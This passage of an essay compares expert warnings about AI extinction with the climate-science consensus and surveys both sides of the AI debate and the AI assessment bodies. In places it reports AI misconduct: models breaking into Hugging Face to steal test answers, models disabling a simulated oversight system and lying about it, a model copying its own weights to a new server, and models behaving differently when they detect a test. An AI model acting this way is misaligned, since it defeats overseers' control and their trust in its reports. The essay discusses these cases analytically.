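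On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a note he put the risk of losing control, which is not the same as the risk of extinction, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the annual risk to rise to about 6% in the second and third years if nothing has gone wrong before then. His 2023 estimates covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so they can't show how far his view has shifted. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, described him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress, which made his alarm more notable.

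Hinton told BBC Newsnight the same day that a 10% risk of human extinction was a reasonable estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability for "literal extinction", though he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) nevertheless listed him among nine experts warning that AI could "kill us all very soon".

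Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". His remarks appeared on 29 September in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post about video testimonials that the safety non-profit Palisade Research collected from worried researchers.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
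|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None ("could") |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None ("could") |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Hinton | Extinction | None given | 10% is reasonable |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
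| Amodei (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

Three of these people mention 10%, but only Hubinger gives it as the probability of extinction within a fixed period. Nolan noted that his figure was close to the 10% median from a 2022 survey of AI researchers on the inability to control AI. The resemblance is misleading because the survey question also covered disempowerment and had no time limit, which makes Hubinger's estimate considerably more pessimistic.

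### The dissenters' reasons

In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor engineering by OpenAI, whose isolated test environments he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

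Marks drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of break-in, writing that no one had asked the systems to hack real companies. Both descriptions can be accurate. OpenAI had asked its models to do well on a test, and they tried to do so by stealing the answers. Better containment might have stopped them, as LeCun argues, but the developers had not intended a theft, so the incident still counts as misalignment. Marks and LeCun disagree instead about whether good engineering will still be enough when the systems are far more capable. LeCun regards any p(doom) as a wild guess, though he has also called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios reported.

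Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also blames bad engineering. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". As he summarizes Hinton's argument for it, scientists understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then combine what countless copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation a serious danger, but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans.

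Andrew Ng has focused on people's motives for giving such warnings. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025), he wrote that scenarios of AI taking over are based more on science fiction than on science, and that exaggerated fears do real harm. He accused companies that train large models of pushing for rules that would burden their competitors, including developers of open models. In March 2026 he published a long criticism of what he called the anti-AI coalition. *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (gu-log, 2026) summarised it as an attempt to distinguish genuine concern from manufactured fear. Both of Ng's pieces predate Coxon's resignation. His point about motives is a reason to distrust some of the people giving warnings, but it doesn't settle whether a capable system could escape control.

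Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term does not imply that AI will have little impact. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for policy.

Part of their case is that institutions will have time to adapt if AI spreads slowly. In a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products on it and from the spread of those products through society, and he stresses the large gap between models and useful products. According to a summary by Velikov, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people owe their power to tools and not to raw intelligence, so a more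 intelligent system would not automatically gain power over them. They also think developers can control AI without fully solving alignment, through monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. They would rather make society resilient than try to keep AI in a few hands, because concentrating it creates single points of failure.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that AI diffuses slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's containment failed, which counts against relying on control, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In a later guide to their essay, they found it "strange" that a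 single product release, GPT-5, had changed readers' minds about where AI was heading, and they planned a book on the same thesis for 2027, according to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

### The charge of marketing

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was also planning an offering. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' claims that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Jordan adds that a listed company could excuse missed targets by telling shareholders it was busy saving the world.

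The charge fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Jordan's remark that people who resign in this way "already have their stock options" therefore appears wrong about Coxon's Anthropic equity, though it could still apply to any shares from his longer time at OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Christiano says he owns no OpenAI equity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, but this is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation because Thomas has not had to do it.

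The timing also does little to support the charge. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023, so the warnings began long before either company was about to go public. Many of the 2023 signatories were academics with no AI company to promote. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on what several leading companies are trying to build.

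Executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are more open to suspicion. The letter doesn't ask their companies to slow down, so they gave up nothing by signing, and rules written with their help could protect their lead. Their conduct has been mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training to investigate incidents involving unauthorised actions by their models, but OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way because companies routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

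The sceptics disagree about who benefits from the warnings. Ng thinks a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to attract investors, but LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and says they hurt the whole industry. One of President Trump's advisers demanded a halt to Anthropic's share offering within days of Coxon's post, which supports LeCun's view.

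People who act against their own interest are probably sincere, but they can still be mistaken. LeCun attributes the fear inside AI companies to "paranoia", and Jordan attributes much of it to young employees who have never built ordinary products. Both explanations are compatible with sincere fear. Axios argued that it is reckless to dismiss people who see models before their release, but conceded in the same article that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

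## How climate science established its consensus, and what AI has in its place

Outsiders can do little to check a warning that is based on what a researcher has seen inside an AI company. Climate scientists publish their evidence, so people can measure how far they agree by counting papers, without having to rely on surveys or signatures.

### Counting papers

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published the first well-known count in *Science* in December 2004. She sorted 928 abstracts from journals published between 1993 and 2003. Her search term was "global climate change", which the article gave as "climate change" until the journal corrected it in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). Three-quarters of the papers accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was changing the climate, and none rejected this. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no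 position on the cause of present warming.

The famous 97% figure comes from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 by their position on the cause of warming. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% expressed no position. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the roughly 4,000 abstracts that took a position.

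Critics object that this calculation leaves out two-thirds of the papers, and that only about a third of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming. They are right that the papers were left out, and it misquotes the result to say that "97% of climate papers" attribute warming to humans. But an abstract has little room for anything except the paper's own findings. A study of coral in warm water doesn't need to restate the cause of global warming, just as a study of antibiotics doesn't need to restate that bacteria cause infections.

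Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own full papers, to check whether many of the abstracts that took no position came from sceptical papers. If they had, the share of endorsements should have dropped. The share of papers with no position fell to 35.5%, but 97.2% of the rest still endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14% of the authors replied, about the same response rate as in Grace's survey of AI researchers, but non-response bias matters much less when agreement is this strong. Even if authors whose papers did not endorse the consensus had been only a third as likely to reply, the true share of endorsements would still be about 92%. The economist Richard Tol, a prominent critic of the team's methods, wrote that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus itself.

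Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. When they searched the whole collection for words that sceptics tend to use, they found 28 sceptical papers. Most of the apparent rise from 97% to over 99% comes from dividing by all publications, including those that took no position. Cook's data would have given 99.3% by that method. The share of sceptical papers seems to have fallen from about one in 140 to one in 750, though the second figure rests on only four papers.

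Surveys of climate scientists give similar results. When Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman polled Earth scientists for a 2009 paper, 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and were actively publishing on it said human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures.

A count of papers would reveal much less about expert opinion on extinction from AI. Most AI papers do not mention it, and the people who write about it usually do so because they are worried or want to rebut those who are. The other papers' silence does not show that the matter is settled, since many of Grace's respondents said they had barely thought about it.

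### What climate scientists agree on

The papers in Cook's 97% agreed that humans are causing global warming. This is a weaker claim than that humans are causing most of it, and critics have accused the team of blurring the two. On Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded, the team replied that it had separate categories for papers that quantified the human contribution. Only 75 abstracts fell into those categories, of which 65 (87%) attributed most of the warming to humans. Of the 237 full papers that their own authors placed in those categories, 228 (96%) did the same.

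These samples are small, but the stronger claim doesn't depend on them. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded with 95% confidence that humans had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

The consensus is therefore about the cause of a change that has already happened. It doesn't cover how bad the worst case could be, how likely that case is, or what governments should do about it. The IPCC describes severe harm, but it rates its confidence in each of those findings separately, and many of the ratings are lower. Oreskes likewise wrote in 2004 that many details of the climate were still poorly understood and that the question of what to do remained open. People who say experts agree on extinction from AI as they agree on climate change are comparing a forecast of the worst possible outcome with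 an explanation of past measurements.

### How the IPCC reaches its findings

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own.

Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects them. The bureau looks for expertise first, but also for a balance of regions, of men and women, and of newcomers and veterans. For the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, it chose 234 people from 66 countries, who cited more than 14,000 papers.

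Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The 2021 volume drew 78,007 comments. The authors have to consider every comment and record their response, and review editors check that they do.

Each volume also has a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line at a meeting with the authors. They adopt a sentence only when no government still objects to it, and the authors can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept the long report as a whole without editing each line.

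This procedure is slow, and governments sometimes weaken or remove sentences that scientists wanted to keep. But governments can't easily disown the sentences they approved, and nobody can plausibly dismiss a sentence as the opinion of one camp when both oil exporters and low-lying island states have approved it.

### Calibrated language

IPCC authors use ordinary words for probability, but each has a fixed meaning:

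| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, shows how much the authors trust a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how well studies agree. Low confidence means that the authors have little evidence to judge by, not that the finding has a low probability.

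The Sixth Assessment Report, for example, gives 0.8°C to 1.3°C as the "likely range" of human-caused warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. "Likely" means an assessed chance of at least 66% that the true figure lies in that range. Measured warming over the same period was about 1.06°C, so the best estimate is that humans caused essentially all of it. Even the bottom of the range would make them responsible for three-quarters. "Likely" applies only to the amount of warming. The report calls it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet, and gives no probability because it treats this as an established fact.

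The IPCC's likelihood scale is a poor fit for the AI surveys. An IPCC term expresses a judgement that a team of authors reached together after assessing the evidence, whereas the 5% from Grace's survey is only the median of separate guesses. On the IPCC scale, that 5% would fall at the edge of "extremely unlikely", which sounds far more reassuring than most headlines about the survey. When evidence is thin and experts disagree, IPCC authors can report low confidence and give no probability. The official assessments of AI have done something similar, though without defined terms.

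### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, which more than 30 people wrote. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated his expert advisers, who gave "technical feedback only". The published list of those countries includes China but not the United States. Reviewers from civil society and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also commented on the draft. No government approved the wording, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual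 contributor, including the chair.

The contributors disagree about the risk of extinction. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who criticized Grace's survey. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. Given this range of views, it would have been surprising if they had agreed on a single probability.

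Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They report that "some experts give credence" to outcomes as severe as human extinction, without endorsing that view.

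The group itself judged that the systems of 2025 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from shutting it down, in combination and in the real world. At that time, AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so they did not expect these limits to be permanent.

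### The UN scientific panel

The second body resembles the IPCC more closely in form. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, it aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, including Russia and China, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its members include two Americans, but they serve in a personal capacity.

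The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC's 2021 volume took about three years to write. The panel has full control of its report's text, which does not need government approval. The text represents "a broad consensus" among the panel's members, though no member has to endorse every point.

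| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1990 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Authors | 234 scientists for the 2021 volume | Over 30 writers under a chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who settles the text | Authors write it; governments approve the summary line by line | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The panel's members, by broad consensus |
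| Defined scale of likelihood | Yes | No | No |

Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies have to balance the needs of governments and scientists. Governments want assessments that fit political realities, but scientists are credible only if they are free from political influence. The IPCC handles this by having scientists write its reports and governments approve them. Both AI bodies have given scientists almost complete freedom, which lets the bodies work faster but leaves governments free to ignore the results.

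The *Preliminary Report* sounds more worried about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report does. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more independence, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The report gives no probability and does not mention human extinction. It also does not discuss how far experts disagree about loss of control, although the panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel can't assess disasters that begin with autonomous weapons.

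Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a modest claim, because scientists can rarely guarantee that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe, and the lack of a guarantee is compatible with a high probability or a very low one.

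The panel's latest text on the subject is a September 2026 brief about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel's next brief, described in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers how countries can benefit from AI. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

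The two bodies define "loss of control" differently. In the International AI Safety Report, it means that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In the September brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which could be true only briefly. The report found that systems at the time could not cause loss of control, and within seven months the brief found that the conditions for it had all come together. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, although the Hugging Face incident was new and serious.

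The two assessments are also not fully independent. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and he has signed public statements about extinction and superintelligence. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites that report repeatedly, so where the two assessments agree, the panel is partly repeating the report.

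### The evidence beneath each claim

Several kinds of evidence, gathered by different methods, support the conclusion that humans are warming the planet. Thermometers have recorded the warming. Laboratory physics explains why carbon dioxide traps heat, an effect scientists have understood since the nineteenth century. The pattern of warming helps rule out other causes. A brighter sun would warm both the air near the ground and the upper stratosphere, but satellites have recorded warming near the ground and cooling in the upper stratosphere, which is the pattern greenhouse gases produce. Ice cores and sediments show how the climate responded to changes in carbon dioxide long before anyone burned coal.

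People can also check climate models' past projections. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations. Some of the others were wrong because they assumed the wrong emissions, and after the team corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched.

AI researchers have also measured trends, but mainly in capability. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Physicists can calculate how much extra heat a given amount of carbon dioxide will trap, but nobody has a tested theory that converts the length of a software task into a probability that people will lose control of AI.

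Experiments on existing models provide a second kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to seek the coin. In another experiment, some models that had been told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In a third, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server.

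These experiments show that misaligned behaviour happens and that several ingredients of loss of control already exist in simple forms. They can't show how often such behaviour would occur without the researchers' set-up, or whether a more capable system would combine the ingredients successfully. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is "still insufficient evidence" to tell whether today's findings will carry over to future loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in later provided some evidence from outside the laboratory, but it was a theft of test answers, and the case that such behaviour could lead to human extinction still rests on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

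AI researchers also face two measurement problems that climate scientists do not. First, AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can behave differently, so a good result may mean either that a model is safe or that it detected the test. Second, climate data are mostly public, but the UN panel points out that government experts mainly see the AI test results that developers choose to share.

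Some of this contrast comes from comparing a past event with a future one. Climate scientists also have to make assumptions about the year 2100, especially about how much carbon people will emit. But they can put those assumptions into models whose physics they have tested against past climate. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have to estimate the equivalent of the physics as well, including what goals an advanced system would acquire and whether people could stop it.

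The AI assessors come closest to the kind of agreement found in climate science when they describe the present. Both bodies accept that models sometimes break instructions, that existing tests can miss dangerous behaviour, and that developers lack reliable methods for controlling much more autonomous systems. Other researchers can check these claims on existing models, and accepting the claims doesn't require believing that extinction is likely.

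### Disagreement in a young field

Experts usually disagree about a subject before they agree, and climate scientists did too. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC did not expect observations to confirm a stronger greenhouse effect beyond doubt for a decade or more. By 1995, Oreskes writes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, it had found strong evidence that human activities were affecting the climate. In 2001 it called human influence the "likely" main cause of recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human-caused warming "unequivocal". Greenhouse gases were warming the planet throughout those years, so it would have been wrong to take the uncertainty of 1990 as a sign of safety.

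The same reasoning applies to AI. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems "will stay controllable". Both AI bodies describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early but may get proof too late if they wait for it.

This doesn't show that the worried side is right, because researchers in young fields have also raised false alarms. Climate science is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because AI research is at an earlier stage. In 1990 scientists already understood how greenhouse gases trap heat, and were mostly waiting for the warming to stand out from natural variation. Bengio and colleagues say AI research still lacks detailed models of how a loss of control would unfold, estimates of the uncertainty, and a way to tell when a model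 has become dangerous enough to require action.

Climate scientists could also wait for the effect they had predicted and then measure it. No one could confirm a forecast of human extinction that way, so any consensus among AI experts on that risk would have to rest on better theory and on smaller failures, such as the one at Hugging Face.

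## What climate scientists say about the worst outcomes

The IPCC expects climate change to cause severe and partly irreversible harm, but it does not project human extinction. The impacts volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2022, covers research up to 1 September 2021, according to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*. The IPCC tends to have less confidence in its findings about the more extreme outcomes.

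### Severe harm in the IPCC's findings

The findings in this table come from the *Summary for Policymakers* (Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues) and *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues), a chapter of the same volume.

| Subject | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Extreme heat has already killed people in every region | Very high |
| Health | Illness and premature deaths will increase significantly | High |
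| Food | Warming of 2°C or more by mid-century will cause malnutrition, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central and South America and small islands | High |
| Water | From 3°C, some ways of managing water reach limits that no further adaptation can overcome | Medium |
| Coasts | About a billion people will be at risk from coastal hazards by mid-century | High |
| Displacement | Floods, storms, drought and rising seas will displace more people | High |
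| Conflict | Climate has a weak influence on conflict compared with social and economic factors | High |
| Tipping points | The risk of abrupt, large-scale changes becomes very high somewhere between 2.5°C and 4°C | Low |

Between 50% and 75% of the world's population could face periods of life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment on how climate change impacts the world*. This range measures exposure, not deaths. Camilo Mora and colleagues, who published similar figures in 2017, counted conditions as deadly if they resembled those in which people had died in past heatwaves. They found that about 30% of the world's population already experienced such conditions on at least 20 days a year. Under mid-range emissions, the IPCC volume's health chapter projects about 250,000 extra deaths a year by 2050 from heat, undernutrition, malaria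 and diarrhoeal disease.

O'Neill and colleagues, writing for the IPCC, are cautious about blaming climate change for harm that has several causes. They say that malnutrition clearly responds to the weather in some regions, particularly in Africa, but that evidence of an effect from long-term climate change is "largely lacking". They also find too little evidence to attribute any armed conflict to climate change.

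Some of the damage would be permanent. Of the land species that scientists have assessed, 3–14% would probably face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5°C of warming, 3–29% at 3°C and 3–48% at 5°C. These ranges are wide because the projections are uncertain. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, changes abruptly or irreversibly. Cooling the planet afterwards might not undo the change.

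When Pörtner and colleagues write about extinction in their IPCC report, they mean the extinction of other species. They say with medium confidence that rising seas pose an "existential threat" to some small islands and low-lying coasts. A country could lose all its land this way while its people survived elsewhere. The IPCC has not estimated the probability of human extinction, so the report does not prove that the risk is zero.

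### How much warming to expect

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' emissions with their climate targets. The 2026 edition, published on 21 October, estimates that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C under countries' commitments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The estimate for current policies is the same as in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), which had lowered it from 3.1°C the year before. A separate UNEP report from September 2026 estimated roughly 2.6°C under current policies and put long-term warming so far at 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026).

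Warming will now exceed the 1.5°C target, at least for a time. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even in the best scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before declining. Every five years of emissions at the current level raises the peak by about 0.1°C, according to the excerpt of UNEP's report in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

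Climate scientists' own expectations are similar. In 2024 The Guardian contacted all 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018 whom it could reach, and 380 (45%) replied, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). The Guardian's *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* (2024) reported that almost 80% of respondents expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century and almost half expected at least 3°C. Only 6% thought warming would stay within 1.5°C.

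The response rate was three times that of Grace's survey of AI researchers, but more than half of the experts still did not reply. Even so, the true share expecting 2.5°C or more would be below half only if people with that expectation were more than three times as likely to reply as the others. In a second survey, of 211 IPCC authors, most again expected more than 2°C of warming, although over two-thirds thought the world might reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century (Lejtenyi 2024).

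The scientists in these surveys answered questions about temperature, which scientists can measure, and not about extinction. Their answers also depend on what governments will do, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. Many of the Guardian's respondents foresaw famines, conflicts and mass migration, a future the newspaper described as "semi-dystopian". But Peter Cox of the University of Exeter, one of the scientists it quoted, said that climate change is already dangerous, rather than becoming so at 1.5°C, and that passing 2°C would not be "game over".

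### Why warming is unlikely to kill everyone

No one appears to have surveyed climate scientists on the probability of human extinction. The argument that extinction is very unlikely is based on examining how warming could kill everyone and what would have to happen at each step.

Extreme heat is the most direct route to the worst outcomes. People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is hot and humid enough. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, a measure of heat and humidity taken with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Several hours above that temperature would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade, and later experiments with volunteers suggest that the danger starts several degrees lower. Sherwood and Huber calculated that some regions would start to exceed the limit for long periods at about 7°C of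 global warming. At 11–12°C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. Warming of 2.8°C could make outdoor work deadly in the hottest parts of Asia and the Gulf, but Scandinavia and Patagonia would remain well below the limit.

Crop failure could reach people who never experience such heat. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that four leading maize regions have a 7% chance of losing more than a tenth of their production in a given year at 2°C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4°C. A loss of that size could raise prices and cause severe hunger in poor countries, but most of the crop would survive. For everyone to starve, harvests would have to collapse on every continent for years, faster than farmers could switch crops or move to land that warming had made more fertile. About a third of the world's grain goes to animals, and people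 could eat much of it in an emergency. These buffers depend on money and trade, so they would protect humanity as a whole much better than they would protect the poor.

A runaway greenhouse effect would leave no refuge. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas and causes further warming. A planet usually reaches a new balance because a hotter surface gives off more heat to space. But a very humid atmosphere can release only about 280 watts per square metre, so if the Earth absorbed more energy from the sun than this, it would keep heating until the oceans evaporated. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, but a steamier atmosphere would absorb more, so the real margin is smaller than 40 watts. In 2012 Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson nevertheless concluded that adding carbon dioxide probably could not trigger a runaway effect, even in principle, though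 they could not rule it out because scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly. The oceans did not evaporate about 50 million years ago, when the Earth was at least 10°C warmer than it is now.

Less extreme feedbacks are harder to dismiss. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which low-lying clouds break up at high concentrations of carbon dioxide and add about 8°C of warming. Added to the warming that came before it, this could raise temperatures into the range where Sherwood and Huber calculated that most inhabited land would become deadly. In the simulations, the clouds broke up at about 1,200 parts per million, almost three times the present concentration. Reaching that level this century would take far higher emissions than current policies imply or a large release of carbon from soils and forests.

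War could kill far more people than the warming that helped cause it. O'Neill and colleagues find that climate extremes are associated with more conflict, but this is mostly low-level violence in places that are already poor and politically divided. They have only low confidence that the risk of armed conflict would become severe worldwide, even with high warming. For warming to cause extinction through war, it would have to lead to a war between nuclear powers that would not otherwise have happened, and that war would have to kill everyone. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block sunlight and cause a famine that kills more than five billion people. Billions would still survive, and countries such as Australia would be among the least affected.

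Each route therefore requires either much more warming than anyone expects this century or a long series of failures that leaves no survivors. People who expect extinction from AI argue that a misaligned system, unlike greenhouse gases, could adapt to people's defences and deliberately seek out survivors. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore reassures them less about AI than about climate change.

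### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues argue that the greatest danger comes from hazards combining or setting off other crises, which is missed when each hazard is assessed alone. A cyclone can knock out the power supply shortly before a deadly heatwave, and a harvest failure can cause a financial crisis or a war. Warming could also weaken societies so much that they could not recover from another disaster, such as a pandemic. The team, which includes the climate scientists Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton, calls the possibility of worldwide collapse or eventual extinction "dangerously underexplored".

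The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" defines "global catastrophic risk" as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. It defines "extreme climate change" as at least 3°C of warming by 2100. It doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. The paper argues that researchers neglect the worst cases, citing among other evidence a text analysis that found IPCC reports discuss at least 3°C of warming less often than its likelihood justifies. It attributes this neglect to the Paris Agreement's lower targets and scientists' fear of sounding alarmist, and calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

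Kemp and colleagues give several reasons to take high temperatures seriously. Even if scientists knew how much carbon dioxide people would emit, they would not know how much the planet would warm. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes 3°C of warming, but Kemp and colleagues put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 18%. They also project that by 2070, around two billion people could live in places where the annual average temperature exceeds 29°C. Only about 30 million people live in places that hot today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

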